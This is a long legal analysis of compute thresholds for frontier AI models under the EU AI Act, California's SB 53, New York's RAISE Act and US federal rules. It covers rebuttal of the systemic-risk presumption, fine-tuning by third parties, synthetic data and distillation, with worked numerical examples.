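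A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The procedure suits a provider whose model has since fallen behind its rivals or lost its users. A provider who thinks the original decision was wrong would presumably have to go to court, since that complaint is not a new reason.

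| | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Designation under Annex XIII | Designation after a failure to notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| What puts the model in the tier | The operation count | A decision that its capabilities or impact are equivalent | A decision about a model that already met the capability condition |
| When the duties start | When the model meets the condition | When the Commission informs the provider | When the model met the condition, so before the decision |
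| Way out | Arguments sent with the notification | Reassessment after six months, for new reasons | Article 52 provides none |

### Arguing a model out of the tier

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 floating-point operations, so the notice can be due before training starts. With the notice, the provider may argue that the model, "due to its specific characteristics", does not pose systemic risks. Article 52 describes this as exceptional, and the Commission must reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated".

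Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Raising some doubt about the model's abilities is not enough. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities and so cannot pose systemic risk, which is by definition specific to such capabilities.

As evidence of performance, the Commission wants benchmark results if the model exists and forecasts if it does not. It mentions scaling analyses as one source of forecasts. In a scaling analysis, a developer trains several small versions of the planned model, measures each one and extends the trend. Suppose versions trained with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP score 41%, 52% and 63% on some test. Each tenfold increase in compute has added 11 points, so a full run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should score about 75%. If the leading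 models score 92%, the provider can argue that its model will not be among them.

The Commission would be right to look for weaknesses in such a forecast. The trend may not hold at larger sizes. The provider chooses which test to show, and might pick one on which its model does badly. Erben and colleagues conceded that a little extra training can sharpen particular skills, so a model that trails the leaders when pre-training ends might catch up after a few weeks of reinforcement learning.

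The Commission strongly advises providers that contest the presumption of systemic risk to send much more than test scores. It asks for the model's architecture, the numbers of parameters and training examples, the data selection methods, the training techniques, the kinds of input and output, the tools the model is likely to use and the length of text it can handle at once. It will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train therefore starts from a better position than one whose model took 9 × 10^25, although the same presumption applies to both.

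The definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with "the most advanced models" but does not specify whether those must be models of the same kind, which could decide some of these cases. A company might spend 2 × 10^25 FLOP on the best video generator in the world. That model would be at the frontier of video generation but would have a narrow range of abilities compared with the leading language models, which can write software and answer questions in chemistry. The Commission asks providers what kinds of output their models produce, so it evidently considers this relevant, but it has not explained which comparison it would make.

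Planned or existing safeguards do not exempt a model from being classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission considers that a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks even if its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests or added filters, and that the provider must keep assessing and reducing those risks. Safeguards count later, towards meeting the provider's duties. Executive Order 14110 took the same approach. The approach makes sense because safeguards can fail and a developer can remove them, and a regulator would otherwise have to reconsider a model's status each time its filters changed.

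This leaves little room for the other argument that Article 52 allows, that a model has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk. The Commission accepts that such cases may exist but gives no example. Because the provider can't rely on safeguards, it would have to point to something in the model itself that makes its capabilities harmless, and it is hard to think what that would be in a general-purpose model as capable as the best ones.

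### The duties run while the Commission decides

A provider that contests the classification owes the full set of duties from the time its model meets the condition, even while the Commission considers its arguments. The duties continue if the Commission rejects the arguments, and end only when it informs the provider that it has accepted them. Suppose a model passes 10^25 on 1 March and the Commission accepts the provider's case on 1 September. The provider still had to evaluate the model, manage its risks and report incidents during those six months.

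Article 52 also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. A long review therefore burdens the provider more than the Commission, because even a provider that expects its argument to succeed has to prepare for a rejection. If a model is close to the threshold, its provider may find it cheaper to accept the classification or plan a slightly smaller training run.

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file, while protecting other companies' business secrets. The Commission must also give reasons for its final decision.

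An acceptance is not permanent either. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to be incomplete, incorrect or misleading, and the Commission may then reverse its decision. It may also designate the same model later under Annex XIII. For example, a provider could win by arguing that its model is not especially capable, and the Commission could still designate the model two years later because it is widely used in Europe.

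### A standard that moves

The definition of high-impact capabilities sets no fixed level of ability. It refers to the most advanced models, which change every few months, so the Commission concludes that the standard will rise. It says it will judge whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. Under the Commission's reading, a model need not be the best in the world to qualify, and how far behind the leading model it can be is decided case by case.

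Because the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP while the leading models improve, the presumption should become easier to rebut for a run of a given size. If compute keeps growing at the fourfold yearly rate that Heim and Koessler report, the largest runs in December 2026 would use about six times as much compute as those in August 2025. The provider of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have a much better case for rebuttal if it notified the model at the later date. The Commission can also raise the threshold by delegated act, a power covered in a later section.

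Article 52 treats older models differently depending on how they entered the systemic-risk tier. If the Commission designated a model under Annex XIII, the provider can ask after six months for a reassessment on the ground that newer models have overtaken it. If a model entered through the compute presumption, the provider makes its arguments with the notification, and neither the article nor the guidelines describe a later opportunity. On a strict reading, such a model stays in the tier for as long as it is on the market, however far it falls behind newer ones. The Commission might well agree to reassess it, but has not committed to doing so.

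### The lower line at 10^23

These rules apply only to general-purpose models, and the Commission uses a separate, much lower compute figure to help identify those. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. This definition is hard to apply, and thousands of developers may need to apply it. The Commission's guidelines therefore give an indicative criterion, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text.

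The 10^23 FLOP figure comes from a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, which mentions models with at least a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, according to the rule of thumb from the opening section. The Commission proposed a different value during the consultation in spring 2025. It changed that value because the examples of models below 10^23 FLOP came from universities and non-profit groups that had trained them for research, and it did not think such models were representative of those the Act should cover.

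The EU's threshold of 10^23 operations matches the American order's threshold for biological models only by coincidence. A developer whose model crosses the EU threshold has only the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data. The presumption of systemic risk begins at 10^25 operations, a hundred times as much compute.

The criterion can misclassify a model. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained to transcribe speech using 10^24 FLOP. It meets both parts of the criterion, because it generates text and was trained with ten times the required compute. But if it can only do transcription well, it is not a general-purpose model, and the rules in this part of the Act do not apply. The guidelines treat models that only sharpen images or read text aloud the same way. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP does not meet the criterion, because it generates neither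 language nor pictures.

Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP counts as a general-purpose model if it is in fact general and competent. The systemic-risk tier covers only general-purpose models, so a transcription system trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would fall outside it, despite using three times the 10^25 threshold. Its developer would not need to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

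### How far the guidelines bind

The Act, passed by the European Parliament and the Council, contains the 10^25 presumption, the power of designation, the right to contest classification and the six-month wait. The European Commission added the 10^23 criterion, the explicit statement about the burden of proof, the refusal to consider safeguards and the rule that duties continue during a review. These additions appear in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect.

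The guidelines do not bind providers, as the Commission says in their first section. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could therefore ask the court to hold that Article 52 does allow safeguards as an argument, for instance because they belong to a model's "specific characteristics", and the court could agree.

Still, a provider would be unwise to ignore the guidelines. The Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and it has said it will do so according to its own reading. A provider that departs from that reading can expect a dispute with the Commission, and would be relying on a favourable court judgment that could take years. The guidelines also constrain the Commission somewhat, at least politically, since it would look bad if it punished a provider for following them. But it has kept some discretion by promising to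 assess each case on its facts and to revise the guidelines as technology changes.

### The record to December 2026

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model under the AI Act, accepted a rebuttal, or published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. Press coverage of its enforcement work since August mentions none of these. That is fairly good evidence that there have been no designations and no list, since both would attract attention. It is much weaker evidence about rebuttals, because Article 52 does not oblige the Commission to announce them, and a model that leaves the tier would just be missing from the list.

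According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission classified ChatGPT under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, after the service reported passing that law's threshold for monthly users. The classification requires OpenAI to assess "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content and effects on minors. The AI Act uses the same phrase, but the Digital Services Act's test is the size of a service's audience, and the decision does not classify any of the models behind ChatGPT.

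On 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers under the AI Act began, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests concerned safety, security and independent evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Such requests help the Commission check whether providers are meeting their duties, but they do not determine which tier a model is in.

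The scientific panel that can trigger a designation also exists now. It has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it. Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline covers Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the threshold.

For now, entry to the tier depends on what providers report. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) object that the strictest duties in the Act rest on self-declaration. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify it, but it must first learn that the model passed 10^25 operations, and providers do their own counting.

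## How do the rules add up fine-tuning and successive training runs?

Providers count their own training compute, so they make the first decision about which training to include. That decision matters because developers usually keep training a model after pre-training, first with reinforcement learning and then, after release, perhaps for another year, sometimes on several versions at once. Other companies may then train the model further. California's statute and the European Commission's guidelines both add a developer's own later training to the original run. They differ on training by another company, and neither covers every case.

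### A developer's own later training

SB 53 has the clearest wording. Under section 22757.11(i)(2), the total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The clause has no time limit, so fine-tuning two years after release still counts. The earlier model need not have been a frontier model, so a developer can reach 10^26 operations over successive runs.

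The word "material" may describe only the "other" modifications, in which case every fine-tuning run counts, however small. Or it may imply that fine-tuning counts only when it changes the model significantly. Small runs add few operations, so the interpretation will seldom determine whether a model crosses the threshold, but it does affect whether a developer has to keep records of every minor run.

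In the EU, the count depends on how the European Commission defines a model's lifecycle. The AI Act's recitals tell providers to manage risks throughout that lifecycle, which begins with the large pre-training run that builds the model's general capabilities. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, or has someone do on its behalf, belongs to the same model, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as merging weights, or storing them at lower precision, make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, concludes that an original provider's later training never produces a new model.

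This reading is in some tension with the Act. Under Recital 111, cumulative compute covers activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that the count ends on release day. The Commission evidently disagrees, since it tells providers below the 10^25 threshold to keep monitoring their compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle" and to notify it if the total crosses that threshold. Its position is easy to defend if each improved version is a new deployment, but the Commission's guidelines do not include that argument, and they do not bind a court.

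Executive Order 14110 referred only to models "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. BIS's proposal in the Federal Register (2024) counted any process by which a model learns from data as training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide the training. But the proposal set its threshold for a single run and did not specify whether to add a later run to an earlier one.

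### Crossing a line by reinforcement learning alone

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 37.5 trillion tokens. At the rule-of-thumb rate of 6 operations per parameter per token, that takes 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold of 10^26. The developer then starts reinforcement learning with GRPO, which takes about 8 operations per parameter per token. After roughly 3.1 trillion tokens, it has used another 10^25 operations and the total passes the threshold. On the 16,384 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, running at 40% of peak, the reinforcement learning would take about 18 days. It adds 11% to the pre-training compute, well below the 20% or so that DeepSeek used for the later stages of R1.

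Under SB 53, this company becomes a frontier developer without starting a second pre-training run. If it planned the reinforcement learning from the outset, the words "intends to use" seem to cover it from the first day of pre-training. If it decided on the extra training later, its status probably changes when that training begins.

The same thing can happen in the EU with a tenth of the compute, because the threshold there is 10^25 FLOP. A provider that pre-trains with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 1.5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning ends at 1.05 × 10^25. The European Commission expects providers to estimate their cumulative compute before the large run starts, and that estimate should include any reinforcement learning they have planned.

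It is less clear which parts of reinforcement learning count toward the total. The Commission counts all compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. It also counts compute used to generate private synthetic data, which on a natural reading includes the model's attempts at its tasks. But it excludes compute used to train auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers or a value function that predicts how well an attempt will turn out. PPO, the more compute-intensive method, trains a value function alongside the main model. SB 53 includes computing for reinforcement learning without this exclusion, so the same PPO training may add more to a Californian total than to a European one.

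### Versions that grow from one base

Developers often make several models from one pre-trained base. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train the base, 6 × 10^24 to make a coding version and, separately, 7 × 10^24 to make a chat version. Including the base, the coding version took 9.6 × 10^25 operations and the chat version 9.7 × 10^25. All the training together took 1.03 × 10^26.

California's text supports separate totals better than a shared one. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and the operations used for the chat version did not train the coding version. A regulator could answer that both versions are modifications of the same "preceding foundation model" and that the statute adds up the operations used in such modifications. But it would be unclear which model had crossed the threshold, since no single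 model was trained with that many operations.

The EU's lifecycle concept, by contrast, suggests counting the whole family's compute. If a provider's later work never creates a new model, the coding and chat versions are both the same model as the base. For a family a tenth of the size, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25 operations, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. Yet the Commission's annex on compute counts the operations that contributed to "the model's capabilities", and chat training contributes nothing to the coding version. The Commission also writes about "stages" of development, a term that fits a sequence better than branches, and gives no example of sibling versions. A cautious provider would count the whole family, because an unnecessary notification costs less than a fine for a missing one.

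### Merged and reused weights

A developer can combine two models with the same structure by averaging their weights. Averaging takes almost no computation, but the European Commission counts the compute used to train the original models. Two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each are both below the EU threshold, but their average, at 1.2 × 10^25, is above it. The Commission applies the same rule when a developer starts a new model from old weights, so a new pre-training run resets the count only if it also starts from newly initialized weights.

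Two sibling models share a base, so their compute totals overlap when a developer merges them. In the smaller family, the totals are 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the coding version and 9.7 × 10^24 for the chat version. Adding them gives 1.93 × 10^25 but counts the base twice. Counting each operation once gives 1.03 × 10^25. The guidelines do not address the overlap, though the second figure better fits the phrase "cumulative amount of compute used to train the model", because the developer trained the base only once.

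SB 53 does not mention merging models. Merging might count as a "material modification", but that would add only the small number of operations used to average the weights, and the statute refers to "the original training run" in the singular. If a company averages two of its own models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, its lawyers could defend a total of 6 × 10^25 and the state could argue for 1.2 × 10^26. Under the BIS proposal, the merger would have added nothing, because averaging weights is not learning from data.

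### When another company does the training

Recital 97 of the AI Act says that companies may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", but it does not say how much change makes a model new. The Commission treats a downstream modifier, meaning a company other than the original provider and not acting for it, as a provider only if its work significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

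The European Commission made the criterion relative so that it would treat large and small models alike. Fine-tuning and the original training involve the same number of parameters, so P cancels when one estimate from the rule of thumb, 6 × P × D, is divided by the other. A modifier therefore meets the criterion by using more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. The share rises to a half for a modifier who keeps nearly all the parameters frozen, at 4 operations per parameter per token, and falls to a quarter with GRPO, at 8 operations.

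The Commission acknowledges that few companies now meet the criterion. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly $16 million of chip rental at the 2024 price. The Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking, and it may not keep compute as the measure. In October 2025 its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, released an outside study with a framework for classifying modified models as new based on changes in their behaviour. Such changes are closer than compute to what the Commission's underlying test addresses.

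Under recital 109, a modifier that becomes a provider need only cover the modification in its documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary. Slaughter and May notes that the original provider may have duties at the same time. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the duties of that tier.

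The fallback applies when a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's compute, for instance because the original provider has not disclosed it, and cannot estimate it either. The modifier's threshold is then a third of the legal threshold for the original model's class: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. If the original model entered its class by compute, a third of its actual compute would be at least this much, so the fallback never gives the modifier a higher threshold than the usual rule would. The modifier still needs to know which class the original model is in, and the Commission does not appear to have published its list of systemic-risk models.

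The one-third criterion leaves some gaps:

- **A model over the threshold without a responsible provider.** Suppose the original took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, because the Commission counts the compute behind reused weights. But the addition is only 31% of the original, so the modifier is not a provider, and the original provider did not do the extra training. This can happen whenever the original lies between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25. The Commission could still rely on its broader test of significant change.
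- **Modifications in series.** If one company adds 20% and another adds 20% to the result, neither exceeds a third, although the model has changed by 40%. The guidelines do not say whether the second company should compare its work with the base or with the version it received, or whether one company's separate modifications add up.
- **Fine-tuning through the original provider's service.** The Commission decides case by case who the modifier is, and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. A customer who sends training data to a provider that keeps the weights may therefore not be a modifier at all. The operations would then presumably join the provider's own total.

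American drafters tried fixed amounts. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the California bill as it stood in June 2024, gives the fine-tuning threshold as 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much compute would have created a new covered model and become its developer. With less, they would have created a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable steps to stop it from causing critical harm. Either way, someone would have been responsible for the modified model, which the EU criterion does not guarantee. The fixed amount is 30% of the compute used to train a model at the covered-model threshold of 10^26 operations, close to the EU's one third, but only 10% for a model trained with 3 × 10^26.

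The federal AI Diffusion Rule used both a fixed number and a percentage. According to *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the rule's exemption for open-weight models (those with published weights) did not cover a model developed from an open one with a large amount of further training. The threshold for that training was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. The percentage would have mattered only once an open-weight model passed 10^26 operations.

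A separate clause on controlled models used a different base for its percentage. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule, shows that approved data centres outside a list of favoured countries could fine-tune a controlled model if the fine-tuning took no more than 25% of that model's training operations.

### One modification under each rule

Suppose a firm spends 4 × 10^25 operations fine-tuning another company's model, which took 2 × 10^26 to train. The firm has added 20%.

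| Rule | Line for the modifier | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original figure known or estimable | More than 6.7 × 10^25 | Not a new provider | Commission's non-binding guidelines |
| EU, original figure neither known nor estimable | More than 3.3 × 10^24 | New provider, in the systemic-risk tier | Commission's non-binding guidelines |
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | At least 3 × 10^25 | Developer of a new covered model | Text of a bill later vetoed |
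| SB 53 | More than 10^26, used by the firm itself | Apparently not a frontier developer | Interpretation of the statute |
| Diffusion rule, approved data centre abroad | Up to 5 × 10^25 allowed | Fine-tuning allowed | Text of a rule that BIS never enforced and later rescinded |
| BIS proposal | More than 10^26 in a training run | No notice, if each run stands alone | Interpretation of a rule never finished |

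The two EU rows describe the same training on the same model. The firm is well below the threshold if it knows how many operations the original training used and at 12 times the threshold if it does not, so it has a strong reason to estimate the number. The estimate does not need to be precise, because the firm's work is at most a third of the original training if the original used at least 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The European Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. If an estimate of 2 × 10^26 is 30% too high, the true figure is still about 1.5 × 10^26.

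Of the rules still in force, SB 53 gives the least certain answer. The statute counts the original training run without specifying who must have carried it out, so the modified model has a total of 2.4 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specification for a frontier model, and the firm that modified the model used 4 × 10^25 operations. On that reading, the modified version is a frontier model with no frontier developer responsible for it.

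The state could argue that the specification itself includes the original run, so that the firm meets it by building on that run. But then anyone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it for an afternoon on a single chip would be a frontier developer, and the words "the person has used" would have almost no effect.

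## Do synthetic data, distillation and discarded experiments count?

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model's parameters, so they are training by any definition. Developers also use computation on work that does not directly change the model's parameters, such as generating its training text with another model, training the models that teach or grade it, and running experiments that fail. The European Commission counts some of this work towards the 10^25 threshold and lists what it excludes. The compute thresholds in SB 53 and Executive Order 14110 do not address synthetic data or distillation. New York included a special test for distilled models in the first version of its RAISE Act, then removed it.

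### What goes into the European total

Recital 111 of the AI Act describes cumulative compute as the computation behind all the work a developer does before release to make a model more capable. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. In its guidelines, the European Commission sets a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It considers a complete list of these activities impossible because the methods are too varied and change too fast.

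The recital and the Commission's rule don't quite match. The recital's wording arguably covers a failed experiment, because the developer ran it to improve the model. The Commission leaves the experiment out because it contributed nothing. A court could prefer the recital, but it is hard to see who would bring the case, since providers benefit from the Commission's version and the Commission is the only enforcer.

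The Commission requires a provider to count the forward passes used to generate synthetic data, unless that data is publicly accessible. The count includes data the provider discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer could not have found the best 10 without generating the rest.

The amounts can be large. A forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter per token, so a teacher with 400 billion parameters that writes 10 trillion tokens spends

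2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP,

plus whatever it spends reading its prompts. That is 80% of the EU threshold before the student has learned anything. Training a student with 40 billion parameters on those tokens, at 6 operations each, adds 2.4 × 10^24. The total is 1.04 × 10^25, and the law presumes that the student has high-impact capabilities. More than three quarters of that compute went into writing the data. In general, writing costs more than learning whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student, and filtering widens the gap. If the developer keeps one token in ten, the teacher must write 100 trillion tokens to fill the same data set, which takes 8 × 10^25.

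The wide count applies only to the systemic-risk threshold. For the lower threshold of 10^23, which helps to identify general-purpose models, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A model can therefore be below the lower threshold but above the higher one. For example, a one-billion-parameter student trained on 13 trillion tokens uses 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP, but its cumulative total is about 1.05 × 10^25 if the 400-billion-parameter teacher generated those tokens privately. Since only general-purpose models can pose systemic risk, the student's provider would first have to decide whether such a small model is in fact general and competent.

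### What the Commission leaves out

The guidelines list six kinds of compute that a provider does not have to count. The Commission calls them examples and warns that the list may change.

| Excluded compute | Reason the Commission gives |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | It does not enhance capabilities |
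| Research that helps only through lessons people learn, including failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the provider discards | Its only contribution is what people learned |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | None |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models and value functions | None |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | None |

The last exclusion concerns recomputing activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so training software often discards them and calculates them again. Recomputing all of them adds another forward pass, or 2 operations to the usual 6, and produces the same numbers.

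The exclusions for parent and auxiliary models need more justification, since a good teacher plainly makes a better student. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, argue that even if an auxiliary model's improvement to the main model could be measured, there is no reliable way to convert it into a share of the auxiliary model's training compute. Counting all of that compute would also be strange, because if ten students learned from a teacher that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, each would be assigned the full 6 × 10^25.

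The same study advised the Commission to go further and exclude all generation of reusable synthetic data. Its main argument is that making such data is a separate activity from training, because a developer can store the data, sell it or train a different model on it, as with a data set written by people. The study adds that, in practice, an auditor can't easily tell whether a data set contains synthetic text, or which model wrote it. UltraFeedback, a public collection of graded answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed, with undisclosed compute. The study also argues that a company that generates its own data should not have a higher compute count than one that buys the same data. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111, which names synthetic data generation, conflicts with their advice.

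They would still count data that depends on the current state of the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took about 10^11, so the program used about 540 times as much compute to produce its data as to learn from it. Leaving out the search would exclude nearly all the compute that made the program strong. They would also count a teacher model's forward passes when it supplies "soft labels", its probabilities for every possible next word, because they regard these as tied to one training process.

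The Commission's rule is easier to reconcile with the Act, and it covers cases like the 40-billion-parameter student, whose ability comes largely from text generated by a bigger model. But it depends on records that may not exist. A company that buys private synthetic data is supposed to count the forward passes that generated it, but the seller may not disclose the size of the generating model or how many samples it rejected.

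### The American texts

Under SB 53, synthetic data could count toward the total as one of the "other material modifications" that the statute lists after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's amended act repeats the definition nearly verbatim, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The same argument will therefore arise in both states.

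A developer who wants to leave out synthetic data can argue from the words around "material modifications". Lawyers usually read general words at the end of a list as covering things like those before them. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which come earlier in the list, change a model's parameters, while generating text does not. A material modification must also be one the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer applies a data set to a model only by training on it, and the law already counts that training. California's legislators also passed SB 53 more than a year after the EU named synthetic data generation in a recital, and they did not include similar wording.

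The state could reasonably reply that the computing used to generate text solely for fine-tuning one model should count. The definition lists what the total "shall include", which leaves room for other things. It also refers to "computing for" the original run and "for" later fine-tuning, and generating that text is computing for fine-tuning in the ordinary sense of the words. The law also names reinforcement learning, which consists largely of a model writing attempts. It would be odd to count those forward passes as reinforcement learning but ignore them when the developer collects the attempts, keeps the best and fine-tunes the model on them.

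The state's argument from "other material modifications" is probably its weaker one, because the phrase covers only changes to an existing model. Computing used to generate text for the original pre-training run could count only as "computing for" that run. The state's case is strongest for data made for one model and weakest for text shared by several models.

Whether the operations used to generate synthetic data count matters when a model is near the threshold. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and a 400-billion-parameter teacher generated 10 trillion of the training tokens. Pre-training alone is below California's threshold, but including the operations used to generate those tokens raises the total to 1.03 × 10^26 and makes the company a frontier developer.

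New York may settle the point first. Its Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, whereas SB 53 gives no similar power to the agency that administers it, according to Cooley. A New York rule would not bind California, but a California court interpreting nearly identical wording might find it persuasive.

Executive Order 14110 did not specify which operations counted toward its 10^26 threshold. BIS's proposed definition of training, which required a model to be learning from data, would most naturally have excluded the operations used to generate synthetic data. It would also have counted a distilled model's training operations without adding those of its teacher.

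### New York's test for distilled models

The first RAISE Act is the only law discussed here that made a distilled model's status depend on the model it was distilled from. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models above its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. It also covered any model that a developer made by "applying knowledge distillation" to one of those models at a compute cost above $5 million.

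The bill's threshold for the student was $5 million in compute cost, with no minimum number of operations. At the 2024 rental price used for the cost table in the opening section, $5 million buys about 4 × 10^24 operations, or 4% of the threshold for the teacher. The bill defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run, so the cost of generating training data with the teacher would apparently not have counted. The 40-billion-parameter student would have cost about $3 million to train and would not have been covered, even with a frontier model as its teacher. Including the $10 million spent on generating its data would have put it well over the threshold.

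The definition of distillation also had gaps. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. This excluded a student model as large as its teacher, and a small model that matched its teacher only at writing code. A model distilled from a distilled model was not covered either, because the teacher itself had to meet the 10^26 test.

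Burgher Gray's *New Yorks Raise Act A Critical Assessment* (2026), a law firm's critique, calls this provision a trap for start-ups, giving the example of a company with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to write full safety protocols. The bill's text does not support the example, because the duties fell on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The start-up would have needed to train around twenty such models before the duties applied. The clause mattered mainly to companies that were already large, since it extended their duties from their biggest models to the smaller ones they distilled.

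Governor Hochul's stated objection was more general. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill placed broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the whole article, removing both the distillation clause and the dollar tests for models. The new definitions in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mention neither distillation nor synthetic data. From January 2027, a distilled model will be a frontier model in New York only if its own total exceeds 10^26 operations, as in California.

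A developer may still have to publish a transparency report for a smaller student model. The amended act requires one for a new frontier model and for "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A regulator could argue that a student sold as the compact edition of a frontier model is such a version. The developer would answer that the student is a separate model because it has different parameters.

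### Does a small model inherit its parent's status?

This problem is harder in the EU, because the Commission treats anything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make a broad definition necessary. On that view, if a company trains a 400-billion-parameter model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and distils it into a 40-billion-parameter model, the two count as one model, and both versions are in the systemic-risk tier.

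The exclusion for parent models is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company's student is always the same model as its parent. The Commission lets a provider leave out a parent's training compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". If the two were always the same model, the parent's pre-training would already be in the shared total, and leaving it out would make no sense. The phrase may refer to self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Even then, the model's own pre-training still counts, because the Commission requires providers to include any compute that directly updates the parameters.

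One way to reconcile the two passages is to ask where the student's parameters came from. A student that starts from random values and learns from trillions of tokens has a large pre-training run of its own, which is where the Commission says a lifecycle begins. It would be a new model, and its count would exclude the parent's training. Some developers instead cut layers out of the parent and continue training what remains. That student contains its parent's weights, and the Commission counts the compute behind reused weights, so the student's count would include the parent's 6 × 10^25 operations. This reading fits the text best, but it gives little weight to the Commission's decision to name distillation when explaining why it defines models broadly.

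Treating every student model as part of its parent would subject a model small enough to run on a phone to the Act's strictest duties, even if it were far behind the leading models. Treating every student as separate would exempt some models that nearly match their parents, unless the Commission found and designated them one by one.

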